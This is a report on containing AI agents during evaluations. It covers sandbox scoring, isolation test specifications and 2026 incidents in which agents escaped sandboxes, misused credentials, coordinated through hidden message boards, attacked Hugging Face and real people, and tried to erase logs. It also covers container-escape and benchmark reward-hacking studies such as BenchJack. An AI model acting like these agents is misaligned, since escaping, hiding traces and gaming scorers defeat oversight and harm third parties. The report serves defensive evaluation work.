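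| 1 | Cooperative | A setting directs programs to a proxy, but they can ignore it |
| 2 | Software | The agent cannot get round the filter from inside, but an operator could change it |
| 3 | Kernel | The kernel blocks connections, and the block is irreversible once in force |
| 4 | Structural | The sandbox has no network device |

The taxonomy then links the scores to seven threats. For example, a sandbox addresses data exfiltration (the removal of data without permission) only if the file system, network and credential layers all score at least 2. If the bug-repair environment scored 4, 3 and 1 on these layers, it would fail despite averaging above 2, because an agent could misuse the poorly protected credentials.

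When a laboratory combines several products, it takes the highest score at each layer. This works only if the stronger product covers every route. A strict filter on one container has no effect on a second container whose traffic bypasses it.

The project has scored 26 products and offers a program that people can run inside a sandbox to check the claims. But nearly all the scores came from reading documentation rather than hands-on tests, so they mostly record what vendors say their products do. The article reports no trial in which two assessors independently scored the same sandbox, so the promise that everyone will reach the same verdict is untested here.

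A high score also does not rule out unknown flaws, because it reflects the type of barrier and not whether a particular version of the software is sound. MicroVMs count as structural enforcement, the strongest category, yet OpenAI's agents escaped from them during the company's containment campaign.

Coder's chief executive tried to score the environment from the July incident using public information, but mostly could not. OpenAI had called it "highly isolated" without naming the mechanism, and the public account did not cover resource limits or the file system. The chief executive estimated 2 for the network and 0 or 1 for credentials. Action governance also got 0 or 1, because OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards for the test. Outsiders can audit only what a laboratory discloses, but the seven layers show them which facts to request.

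The author identifies two gaps in the taxonomy. It has no layer for responses after containment fails, such as shutting down automatically or replacing stolen credentials, and it scores whether logs exist and are protected but not how quickly a warning reaches a person. The taxonomy also has no layer for the scorer, so even a perfect result would leave the integrity of the scoring unchecked.

### Choosing how much isolation a test needs

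The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit from AISI helps evaluators decide how much isolation a test requires. Its written protocol divides isolation into three separate axes: tooling, host and network. If a model only needs a calculator to answer questions, evaluators can forbid it to run code, so the host needs little further protection. A hacking test has to allow code, so it requires stronger host and network isolation.

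The toolkit has three extensions for building these environments. One uses Docker Compose to run groups of containers and is the easiest place to start. Another simulates more complex systems using Kubernetes, which can start and stop containers as demand changes. The third uses Proxmox to run virtual machines for high-risk tests. AISI has helped METR, Apollo Research and the US Centre for AI Standards and Innovation adopt the toolkit's open-source parts, which should make it easier to compare their environments.

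Unlike the taxonomy, the three axes have no separate category for credentials or logs. They also serve a different purpose, since AISI leaves the final choice to the people responsible for each test. When AISI released the toolkit, it was mainly concerned that agents might damage infrastructure by accident, and it was still researching defences against models that might deliberately attack their sandboxes. A laboratory that adopts the protocol as its specification therefore needs to check that the level it selects suits the more capable systems it now tests.

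### Turning "no internet access" into requirements

"No internet access" is too vague to test. It could mean that the agent has no browser, that its container cannot open outside connections, or that it cannot exchange data with the internet even through another machine. The laboratory with the bug-repair environment might choose the strictest meaning and write:

*During a run, no program in the virtual machine may exchange data with the internet, directly or through another service. The only exception is that the package proxy may fetch software on an approved list.*

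It can then divide this rule into six requirements. The first four reflect interim advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC recommends refusing connections by default where possible and using allowlists or service-aware proxies for the connections an agent needs.

| Requirement | Test | Evidence to keep |
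|---|---|---|
| The filter refuses all outgoing connections except those to the package proxy | From the virtual machine, run a fixed script that tries each listed type of connection to an internet server the laboratory owns. Pass if nothing arrives | The script, its output and the server's log |
| The rules in force match the approved rules | Export the rules from the running filter and compare them with the approved copy. Pass if they match | Both copies and the approver's name |
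| The sandbox can look up the addresses of internal services only | Ask for the address of an outside website the laboratory owns. Pass if no answer returns and no request reaches the outside address service | The look-up logs from both sides |
| The proxy supplies approved packages and refuses everything else | Request an approved package, an unapproved package and an ordinary web page. Pass if only the approved package arrives | The approved list and the proxy's log |
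| If the filter stops working, all connections close | Stop the filter in a copy of the environment and repeat the first test. Pass if nothing arrives | The time of the stoppage and the script's output |
| A refused connection alerts the operator on duty within five minutes | Make a forbidden request without warning the operator. Pass if the operator responds in time | The alert and the times of the request and response |

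These tests follow fixed steps and need no ingenuity from the inspector. The first two complement each other. The script could reveal traffic that avoids the filter even when the exported rules are correct, but it tries only the types of connection on its list. In the fourth test, three requests would expose a proxy that forwards ordinary web pages, but could miss one that accepts a less common type of request. A pass therefore does not prove that untested routes are closed.

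The laboratory should run all six tests before first use and after each change. It can also repeat the first test automatically at the start of every run, in case someone has altered a setting since the last inspection.

The records should link each run to the environment it ran in. SC Media compares them to a receipt that shows the software version, the configuration, who approved it and what changed. If an evaluator discovers a faulty setting three months later, it can use the records to identify the affected runs. Without them, a customer may not know whether to trust its own results.

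Log retention periods need similar care. Mitiga's co-founder notes that a false tip from an Anthropic model to the police went undetected for 72 days, and that OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days. Google took about four months to confirm another breach. The ninety days for which the bug-repair laboratory must keep logs might therefore be too short, but an inspector who found the laboratory meeting that requirement would still record a pass.

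### When a permitted component is vulnerable

The main objection to this approach is that a laboratory can meet every requirement and still lose containment. In the bug-repair environment, the filter may allow connections only to the proxy, and the proxy may correctly refuse unapproved packages. But if the proxy's software has an unknown flaw, an agent could take control of the proxy and use its outside connection, even though the environment had passed all six tests.

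OpenAI's October findings show that this is a practical problem. After the July incident, the company reduced the connections that its models might use to reach the internet, but kept some to services for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Almost all of these services proved vulnerable, but each had a legitimate purpose, so a strict allowlist could have included them all.

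Advocates of specifications can reply that the requirement was too narrow. It limited which components the agent could contact but not what those components could reach. The laboratory could copy the approved packages to the proxy before a run and then remove the proxy's outside connection. An agent that took over the proxy would then control a store of packages but have no direct route to the internet.

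The laboratory can test this limit without knowing what flaw the proxy might have. It runs the first test again from the proxy, with full administrator rights, as though an agent had already taken control of it. It can treat other services the same way. For example, a machine that collects logs can accept records from the sandbox without having any route to the internet. The NCSC's advice to separate agents from supporting infrastructure where possible follows a similar principle, as does OpenAI's outer barrier, which now cuts its whole training cluster off from the internet.

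With this protection, an agent cannot install a package that nobody copied in advance, so a low score on a task that needs the package may reflect the missing software. The laboratory also needs a safe way to update the store, and the barriers that isolate the proxy can have flaws. The stricter specification reduces the number of components that must be secure, which helps most when the remaining ones are simple and well tested, but an inspector still cannot certify that they contain no zero-days.

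The reply is weaker for tests that need the live internet, such as the AISI evaluation in which agents acted against real people. A specification can name the permitted sites and limit the number of requests, but operators still have to judge what an agent may do to the people who use those sites.

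## The case that neither check is enough, and what the failures of 2026 show

Inspecting a sandbox and attacking it can both miss risks in tests that need the live internet. Both checks examine the environment before the test begins, but an agent can also cause harm with access its operators meant it to have. People who hold the third view want both checks, but they also ask for narrow access, live monitoring and a reliable way to stop a run, so that a flaw nobody found in advance does less damage and stays open for less time.

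OpenAI and AISI both argued for this after their own tests went wrong. OpenAI says in its technical report on the July incident that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. It wants several independent controls for each security objective, covering prevention, detection and mitigation, so that agents would have to defeat all of them at once. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) argues that containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries. Evaluators should assume that a capable model may act outside its task, and limit in advance how far it could get.

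One argument for this view is that checks go out of date. OpenAI notes that security gaps often come from human error, from several unrelated changes over days or weeks, or from an engineer who alters a system without realising that it matters for security. A sandbox can therefore pass every requirement one week and fail the next. OpenAI's remedy includes continuous attacks by its own models, so it draws on the arguments for both strong attackers and layered defences.

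Another argument is that both checks can miss behaviour that appears only when many agents run. In July, agents working on separate tasks left notes for each other in a shared service and reused each other's discoveries. An inspector who examines one sandbox, or a model that attacks it for two days, tests the environment before any such notes exist.

The extra layers cost money and can fail too. OpenAI estimated in August that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. According to its list of publications, AISI has a team that attacks AI companies' internal monitors to find weaknesses in them.

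Five failures from 2026 give some evidence of how much each layer adds. OpenAI replayed one of them with its newer monitors. Every other claim here about what a check would have caught is a judgment based on what caused the failure.

### An open connection in Irregular's scenario

The simplest failure was the open internet connection in Irregular's scenario, which led to disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Anthropic had three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. That rate does not measure how often the connection was open, because a model could complete its task without trying to use it.

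In OpenAI's case, the model that attacked a real website also found and used credentials to operate it. According to OpenAI (2026), the attack exploited a basic weakness in the website and did not require a zero-day. Telling the models that they had no internet access may have made matters worse, since a model that believes it is offline has reason to treat any site it reaches as part of the exercise.

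A conformance test would very probably have caught this, and an attacking model told to send a message outside would very probably have found the connection with one ordinary request. Live monitoring could have raised an alarm at the first outside connection, because an offline environment should have none.

This failure is therefore weak evidence that neither check is enough. It mainly supports doing the easier check on each scenario, because a firm that inspects its general platform once could miss a single scenario with different settings.

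### The package proxy in July

OpenAI's July incident is harder to attribute to a missing inspection. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, but that agents combined zero-days in the package proxy to get past its restrictions. OpenAI does not describe the earlier tests in enough detail to show whether they included an attack by a model of similar ability.

According to OpenAI's timeline, the trouble had started months earlier, on 20 April, when agents first wrote a file to the proxy. On 12 May an agent used the proxy to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May agents had made the proxy contact the internet for them, and a month later they gained administrator rights over it.

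On 5 July, OpenAI took the proxy offline after heavy agent activity caused an outage. It rebuilt the service, blocked the vulnerable routes it knew about and removed the credential that many runs had shared. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt proxy failed, but about 35 hours later agents were on the internet again.

Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

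The tasks also contributed. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they were allowed to reason for longer.

A conformance test would probably have missed the zero-days, because the proxy was a permitted service. But it could have caught the shared credential if the specification had required a separate one for each run. Agents used that credential to build their first message board without exploiting any flaw, and later used it together with a flaw to obtain administrator rights.

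An attack by models of similar ability would probably have found at least one way out. Agents discovered several while assigned other tasks, and OpenAI could have told an attacking model to focus on the proxy. But an attack in June would not have been enough, because agents got out through a different flaw after the July repair. OpenAI would also have had to attack the rebuilt service before it restarted the evaluations on 7 July.

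Live monitoring would also have had a good chance of limiting the damage. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning), but did not run them on these evaluations.

### AISI's runs with the internet switched on

In AISI's case, there was no boundary flaw to find. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Seven models made a total of 122 attempts, each from a virtual machine that separated the agent from AISI's other systems. No agent escaped its virtual machine or tried to.

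AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents used the connection to act against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These rates are poor estimates of how often the models would misbehave elsewhere, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

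In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases people's vigilance stopped the agents where no technical barrier would have.

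An inspector checking the environment against its design would have passed it, because the design called for an open internet connection. An attacking model would have added little. The goals OpenAI gave its attackers in October include reaching the live internet, which these agents could do from the start. AISI could have set a different goal, such as causing an effect outside the simulated network, but no attack was needed to show that an agent with open internet access could do that.

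On 7 July, 18 days before the first unsanctioned action, AISI published a case study in which frontier models tested its research platform for misconfigurations. Even a perfect search for misconfigurations could have left the connection in place, because AISI had opened it on purpose.

The mistake lay in an earlier decision to allow open internet access. AISI says that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reassess it quickly enough as abilities improved. A specification could have forced a reassessment, for example by making permission to use the internet expire whenever a more capable model arrives, so that someone has to justify it again. An inspector can check whether that review took place, but the reviewers still have to reach the right decision.

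The agents' instructions were also incomplete. According to OpenAI, they listed the networks that agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how agents were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the permitted scope. But agents misbehaved even in some runs where they had everything they needed, so better prompts would probably have reduced the problem without eliminating it.

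In preliminary experiments after its July incident, OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and scaffolding used in its public products. That is a large effect for a measure that takes little effort, but it is still weak protection on its own, as the Australian guidance warns.

AISI believes monitoring designed for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July because an agent had sent data through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. An agent that used an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

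A monitor would have struggled, however, to tell planned actions from unplanned ones. The plan included downloading a tool from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but not opening an account there under a false name, and both appear as traffic to the same permitted site. If agents needed the internet only for tools, AISI could have made the distinction easier by allowing downloads from approved sites and blocking messages, uploads and new accounts. That would probably have prevented the worst actions, but it would also have made the test less like a real attack.

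### The Kimi K3 filter bypass

Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had bypassed a filter. In July, AISI and its American counterpart had found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed US models in cyber capability. Evaluators therefore cannot reserve strict containment for the most capable models.

Which check would have helped depends on the type of bypass. If someone had set the filter incorrectly, an inspector who compared the rules in force with the approved rules would probably have noticed. If the rules were correct but the filter handled some requests badly, a red-team attack would have been more likely than an inspection to find the flaw. Monitoring could have missed the bypass if its records came only from the filter, since traffic that avoids the filter may not appear in them. An independent record at the next point in the network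 would reduce that risk.

### OpenAI's August hardening and the September failure

After the July incident, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided case by case which training runs, evaluations and other computing jobs could restart. It also removed the package proxy from the service that had run the July evaluations and required every job there to use a microVM.

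In its longer-term design, OpenAI assumes that some part will fail. It says it now places two independent layers of network isolation around risky code, one at the sandbox and one around the computing cluster. It bars high-risk workloads from both direct and indirect internet access, and is adding tripwires and automatic probes to check that the controls work. In a separate notice about its forthcoming model Astra, OpenAI said it had scaled up robustness testing of its safeguards and security controls.

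On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it "further hardened and red-teamed" its research environments. On 20 September, one of its research models gained limited internet access during an ordinary search task. The cause was a misconfiguration involving DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses.

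A DNS look-up is a message that other machines may pass on, so a laboratory can block every ordinary connection and still leave one open through DNS. Designers can easily overlook DNS because most programs need it and people tend to think of it as a directory rather than a connection.

A conformance test would probably have caught the fault if it had covered look-ups, as the tests at the invented bug-repair laboratory do, but a script that tried only ordinary connections could have missed it. An attack would probably also have caught it, since a model found the route without being told to look for one.

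OpenAI's August statements do not make clear whether the August work had covered this environment. In its 18 August announcement, OpenAI referred to "our research environments" without listing them, and said it had "defined and started implementing" the new requirements. Some training and evaluation of Astra already met the requirements, but a significant number of workloads remained paused until OpenAI could move them to the new environments. On 26 August, OpenAI said that some research workloads were slowly resuming and others needed further upgrades.

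The strictest requirements applied to Astra, cyber models and other cyber-related work. A search task is not clearly cyber-related, though the requirements may have covered it because of the model running it. OpenAI may therefore not yet have hardened the environment that failed, or may have hardened it to a lower standard.

If OpenAI had not red-teamed this environment, the September failure shows that it resumed some work before its new protections were complete, but is little evidence of how well red-teaming works. If OpenAI had red-teamed it and the fault was already there, the red-teaming missed a misconfiguration that a model later found during routine work, which would be strong evidence against relying on red-teaming alone. Someone may also have introduced the fault after the red-teaming, in which case both checks could have been correct when they were done but out of date by September.

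OpenAI could resolve this by publishing which environments it attacked in August, on what dates, and when the faulty DNS setting took effect. Without those details, an outside accreditor can learn very little from the phrase "hardened and red-teamed".

### Which layer would have caught what

The table puts the five cases side by side. The last three columns contain judgments, except for the entry marked as a reported event.

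| Failure | Cause | Conformance test (judgment) | Model attack (judgment) | Live monitoring (judgment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's scenario | An environment meant to be offline could reach the internet | Very probably | Very probably | Probably |
| OpenAI's package proxy, July | Zero-days in a permitted service, made worse by a shared credential | Probably not the zero-days; possibly the credential | Probably, if repeated after the repair | Probably, if staff acted on the alert |
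| AISI's cyber ranges, July | Deliberate internet access with few limits on its use | Probably not | Probably not | Probably sooner than general monitoring did |
| Kimi K3 | A filter bypass | Only if the filter's settings were wrong | Probably | Uncertain |
| OpenAI's DNS fault, September | A misconfiguration | Probably, if the test covered look-ups | Probably | Reported event: an alert came, but the stop was late |

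On these judgments, AISI's case most clearly supports the third view, because neither check was likely to identify the problem. The July incident supports it more weakly, because a strong attack might have prevented the incident, but only if OpenAI had repeated the attack in the two days between the rebuild and the restart. The two misconfigurations mainly show that even organisations that know a simple check is needed can fail to run it, or can run it without covering the right place.

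An evaluator with dozens of changing environments will sometimes skip a check, though supporters of either check tend to assume it will be done thoroughly and on time. This is a practical reason to add more layers, such as monitoring, which can limit the consequences whatever the reason for the gap.

### From the first alert to the stop

Monitoring only helps if somebody acts on it, as the July incident shows. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise what the board meant.

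On 27 June, a security tool detected scanning on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using the package proxy to exchange messages and get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not need to stop. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later.

The alert that led to a stop came on 19 July, 11 days after agents had regained internet access and six days after the main activity at Hugging Face ended. OpenAI investigated it and stopped the active ExploitGym runs shortly afterwards. The company did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

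OpenAI later assessed its newer chain-of-thought monitors and concluded that they would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the best evidence in any of the five cases that live monitoring could have helped.

Three things weaken the replay result somewhat. OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour, so the replay may overstate how well the monitors would handle a new kind. The result also depends on agents writing down what they are doing, which they often did openly in July. And an earlier alert helps only if staff respond differently from those on call on 27 June.

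OpenAI has tried to fix this last problem by changing what responders do when they are unsure. Its system aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light. For the most serious alerts, responders should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

A one-hour response time would have been useful in July. After first running code on a Hugging Face server, the agents took just under 13 hours to gain high-level access across several of the company's computing clusters. But the hour starts only when the monitor detects something, and OpenAI describes the times as targets.

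The new arrangements had an early test in September. Monitoring raised an alert and a person reviewed it, but the run did not stop promptly. Because the delay came after detection, a more sensitive monitor would not have fixed it. OpenAI had already said in August that it was working on a way to end evaluations automatically when the people it alerts do not respond.

AISI responded faster once it was alerted on 28 July. Staff began to review the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines. But the agents had been acting outside their task for up to three days by then, so AISI's main weakness was late detection.

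According to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access and for attempts to escape or aggressively probe a test environment. It blocks any action it flags before the action runs, without waiting for a human decision, then ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic deployed the classifier before resuming external cyber evaluations, which it had paused for several weeks.

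Automatic blocking is fast enough to prevent harm, whereas alerting a person usually only limits it. But a model in a cyber evaluation is supposed to probe and break into things, so the classifier has to distinguish the permitted target from everything else. Each false alarm ends a legitimate run and may make the model look less capable than it is. The distinction would have been easy in Irregular's scenario, because any internet access was unexpected. Internet access was expected in AISI's runs, however, so a classifier that relied on unexpected access could have failed to raise an alarm.

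**Stopping every copy.** Ending one run may also leave behind accounts, access keys and message storage. After the July alert, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. On the day of the alert, agents running on a different model had found access keys left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator rights.

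By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down every workload using the family of models involved. On 29 July, it found one more checkpoint from that family and shut it down too. OpenAI is now building tools that can find and halt evaluations across the company by task, type of agent or type of workload.

Agents also sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the scorer. OpenAI found no case in which these attempts changed the logs that its scorers and monitors used, which supports keeping logs out of an agent's reach.

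### What AISI changed

In its August incident report, AISI said it planned to control internet access in its cyber ranges in more detail, as it already did in all its other evaluations, and to make staff justify granting any access. A new system would monitor each evaluation as it ran and could block actions outside the task. AISI also planned extra checks to confirm that agents could solve each task by the intended route, which would address the faulty prompts.

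AISI's highest-risk cyber tests had to wait until the main changes were made. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring match two of the three additions the third view calls for. The incident report lists no new way to stop a whole run, although monitoring that blocks an action partly serves that purpose.

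Simulation can keep some realism without a live connection. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks reach their victims through software they trust. Mythos 5 had attempted one against a real project in July. Simulation lets evaluators study this behaviour without putting a real maintainer at risk, as long as the model cannot reach the outside world and does not behave differently because it recognises the simulation.

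AISI's next major test also took place in a simulated network. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure it. AISI said the test "was solved the first time we used it". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both completed it, with GPT-6.2 Astra taking just over five hours.

Both models carried out original security research of a kind AISI had not seen before, and it believes their full abilities probably exceed what it measured. Evaluators had to secure the network before they could know this. They face the same difficulty whenever they test a more capable model, because they must choose the containment before they learn from the test how much the model can do.

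## How many flaws models find when they are told to look

OpenAI's October campaign and Dinaburg's three escapes show that models can find previously unknown flaws. Neither gives a detection rate. Measuring one would require a target with known flaws or a second search for comparison.

A few studies have such a target. To test containment, Marchand and colleagues put models in deliberately weakened containers. To test scoring integrity, several teams have had coding agents audit published benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scorer.

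There is little work of this kind. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, places only six papers in its category for escape and adversarial benchmarks, and not all of them test sandboxes. Of the six, RedCode measures whether agents will run or write risky code, while SandboxEval tests an open-source AI safety testing framework for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access.

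### Eighteen containers with a known way out

Marchand and colleagues released SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark of 18 scenarios, in March 2026. Each scenario is a container with a documented flaw that allows escape. In four scenarios the flaw is in orchestration, the software that starts and manages groups of containers. In eight it is in the software that runs a single container, or in its settings. In the other six it involves the kernel and what the container shares with the host.

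The model gets a command line inside the container and, in most scenarios, administrator rights there. It is told that it is in a container and has to get out to read the flag, but not what the flaw is. Nobody monitors the model or tries to stop it, so it doesn't need to avoid detection. The container runs inside a virtual machine, which keeps the model isolated if it gets out of the container.

A security expert rated each scenario from 1 to 5, and two more experts rated the scenarios independently. The three agreed fairly well, scoring 0.816 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement. No two of them differed by more than two levels on any scenario. The table uses the first expert's ratings.

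| Level | Kind of flaw | Scenarios | Estimated time for an expert | Success rate of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obvious misconfiguration | 3 | Under 10 minutes | High |
| 2 | Well-known weakness that takes little searching | 3 | 10 to 30 minutes | High |
| 3 | Needs specific knowledge or several steps | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 40% each |
| 4 | Complex published flaw that needs research | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 0% |
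| 5 | Kernel or runtime flaw that needs deep knowledge | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | 0% |

The estimated escape times at level 4 do not exceed those at level 3, so the levels reflect how complicated an escape is as well as how long it takes.

The first results covered nine models. Each had five attempts at every scenario, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its attempts and Opus 4.5 in 49%. Smaller models escaped much less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 18% of its attempts and GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, in 16%.

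The overall rate for Opus 4.5 implies that it succeeded in all 30 of its attempts at the six easiest scenarios, although a later part of the paper gives the overall rate as 56%. At level 3, each model made only 35 attempts, so the 95% confidence interval around the 40% rate runs from 26% to 56%.

The results at levels 1 and 2 matter most in practice because they cover common misconfigurations, though a checklist would probably catch these too. A model might have added more than a checklist at the harder levels, but the models of early 2026 were unreliable or failed completely there.

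### What a larger budget or a hint changes

Many attempts cost about a dollar at the prices of the time, so a small evaluation firm could afford to repeat them. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. This pattern holds for the 18 scenarios taken together, but a model may make no progress on a single flaw until it has enough tokens to complete the whole escape.

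How a laboratory divides its budget between long and short attempts also matters. In some scenarios, the successful attempts all used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that shorter attempts would have ended too soon. In others, successful attempts varied widely in length, so several short attempts might do better than one long one. A laboratory does not know in advance which kind of flaw its sandbox has, so it would be wise to try both short and long attempts.

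Marchand and colleagues also ran attempts with a hint that revealed the flaw or its general class. With budgets below 100,000 tokens, hints helped both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 a great deal, which suggests that most of the models' early effort went into finding the flaw. With larger budgets, hints roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on the hard scenarios but made little difference to GPT-5.

GPT-5 therefore often failed even when it knew what the flaw was. The escape rate understates how many flaws a model notices, because a model can notice a flaw without being able to exploit it. People who attack a sandbox to repair it want to know about those flaws too, so they should ask the attacking model to report suspected flaws as well as successful escapes.

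Some failures had little to do with ability. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of its attempts, a far lower rate than the older GPT-5's. In 92% of its failed attempts it stopped working before it had used up its budget, and in about 46% of all its attempts it wrote something that resembled a refusal, often a request for proof of authorisation. Opus 4.5, by contrast, kept trying until its tokens ran out.

### Results with later models

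Within two months of the benchmark's release, Marchand and colleagues had tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview solved every scenario, including those at levels 4 and 5, at least once in five attempts. It succeeded in 76 of its 90 attempts (about 84%), while the other three succeeded in roughly two-thirds of theirs.

The success rate rose quickly, since Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and announced Mythos Preview about five months later, in April 2026. But the newer models had 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times as many as the first group. A larger token budget raises the success rate by itself, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from better models.

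The longer attempts also revealed a new kind of failure, in which a model crashed its own sandbox while trying to escape and could do nothing more. This happened in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures and in 47% to 65% of the other three models' failures. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the attack. Without the crashes, Mythos Preview might have scored even higher.

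Of the 75 crashes the newer models caused, 18 took down the virtual machine as well as the container. A laboratory that attacks an environment it uses every day could therefore lose the use of it for a while, which is another reason to attack a copy, as OpenAI did.

The public scenarios are now of little use for telling the strongest models apart, because Mythos Preview has solved them all and more capable models have followed it. The team keeps a separate set of scenarios private.

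### Why planted flaws are easier to find

SandboxEscapeBench measures how well models find and exploit flaws that are already documented. The team chose known flaws because a fixed set gives a stable measure, whereas the set of unknown flaws is open-ended and keeps changing.

Searching for unknown flaws is harder than solving the benchmark. Every scenario in the benchmark has a way out, so it makes sense to keep trying. A real environment may have none, and the attacking model cannot tell when to stop. The planted flaws also have published descriptions, some about ten years old, that may have been in the models' training data. During the benchmark's development, one model recalled a publicly known login key and the web address where the key was stored.

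The study found no new software flaws. All four unintended routes that models took relied on publicly known weaknesses. Two used the default login details, and the other two used old kernel flaws that the team had left in place by accident.

These four routes are still the part of the study closest to adversarial validation. Specialists carefully built each scenario to have exactly one way out, but models found another in some of them. The ingredients of these routes were public, but nobody on the team had realised that they were present in this environment. The team discovered the routes by reading the records of successful escapes, so it would have missed any route that no model took.

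### How BenchJack audits a scorer

Published benchmarks offer a different kind of test, because nobody planted their flaws. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) describes BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent through an audit of a benchmark. The experiments used Anthropic's Claude Code as the agent.

They began by reviewing reported cases of reward hacking and sorting the causes into eight classes:

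1. **Isolation failure:** the agent and the scorer share an environment, so the agent can interfere with the scoring.
2. **Answers shipped with the test:** the agent can reach the reference solution.
3. **Code execution in the scorer:** the scorer runs something that the agent supplied.
4. **Manipulation of an AI judge:** the agent's answer can contain instructions to the language model that grades it.
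5. **Weak text matching:** the scorer accepts answers that merely contain the right words.
6. **Gaps in the scoring logic:** the scorer gives credit without checking the work, for example when an error occurs.
7. **Trust in untrusted output:** the scorer relies on results that the agent could have altered.
8. **Excessive permissions:** the agent has rights that the task does not require.

Both scoring failures in the invented bug-repair laboratory fit this list. The old repair in the version history belongs to the second class, and the altered results file to the seventh.

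The audit has three main stages. In the first, the coding agent reads the benchmark's code to work out how the tests are scored. It finds the program that starts a test, the files that hold the answers and the script or model that does the grading. It also lists all the tasks and marks every point where something the tested agent controls reaches the scorer.

In the second stage, the coding agent goes through the eight classes one at a time. For each flaw it reports, it has to cite the file and line, rate the severity and list the affected tasks. Simpler scanning tools help by searching the code for suspicious patterns, but they are poor at spotting mistakes in the scoring logic.

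In the third stage, the coding agent writes a program that tries to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues made the score the target because a claimed flaw is hard to verify, while anyone can check whether the program gets a perfect score.

This program must start the benchmark in the official way, with an ordinary agent, and may not change the benchmark beforehand. It may use only the information and actions that a model would have during a real test. In a second pass, the coding agent checks that the program obeys these rules, and records only the tasks on which it succeeded.

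### Ten benchmarks and 219 reported flaws

Wang, Li and colleagues applied BenchJack to ten well-known benchmarks with about 8,600 tasks in total. Four, SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE and SkillsBench, cover software engineering or coding skills. The others cover machine-learning engineering, command-line use, desktop computer use, web browsing, network management and a mixture of tasks.

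BenchJack produced a working exploit for all ten benchmarks, and on nine of them the exploit got close to full marks without solving a single task. The exploits succeeded on all 17 tasks in FrontierSWE, all 369 in OSWorld and 74 of the 75 in MLE-bench. The tenth benchmark, AgentBench, combines several unrelated kinds of task, and the exploit worked on only one kind, succeeding on 300 of 903 tasks.

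The audits reported 219 distinct flaws. The total is a poor measure of how easy a benchmark is to cheat, because most of the flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, and one isolation failure that affects every task does more damage than dozens of small errors. The flaws behind the ten exploits came from six of the eight classes, most often isolation failures and trust in untrusted output.

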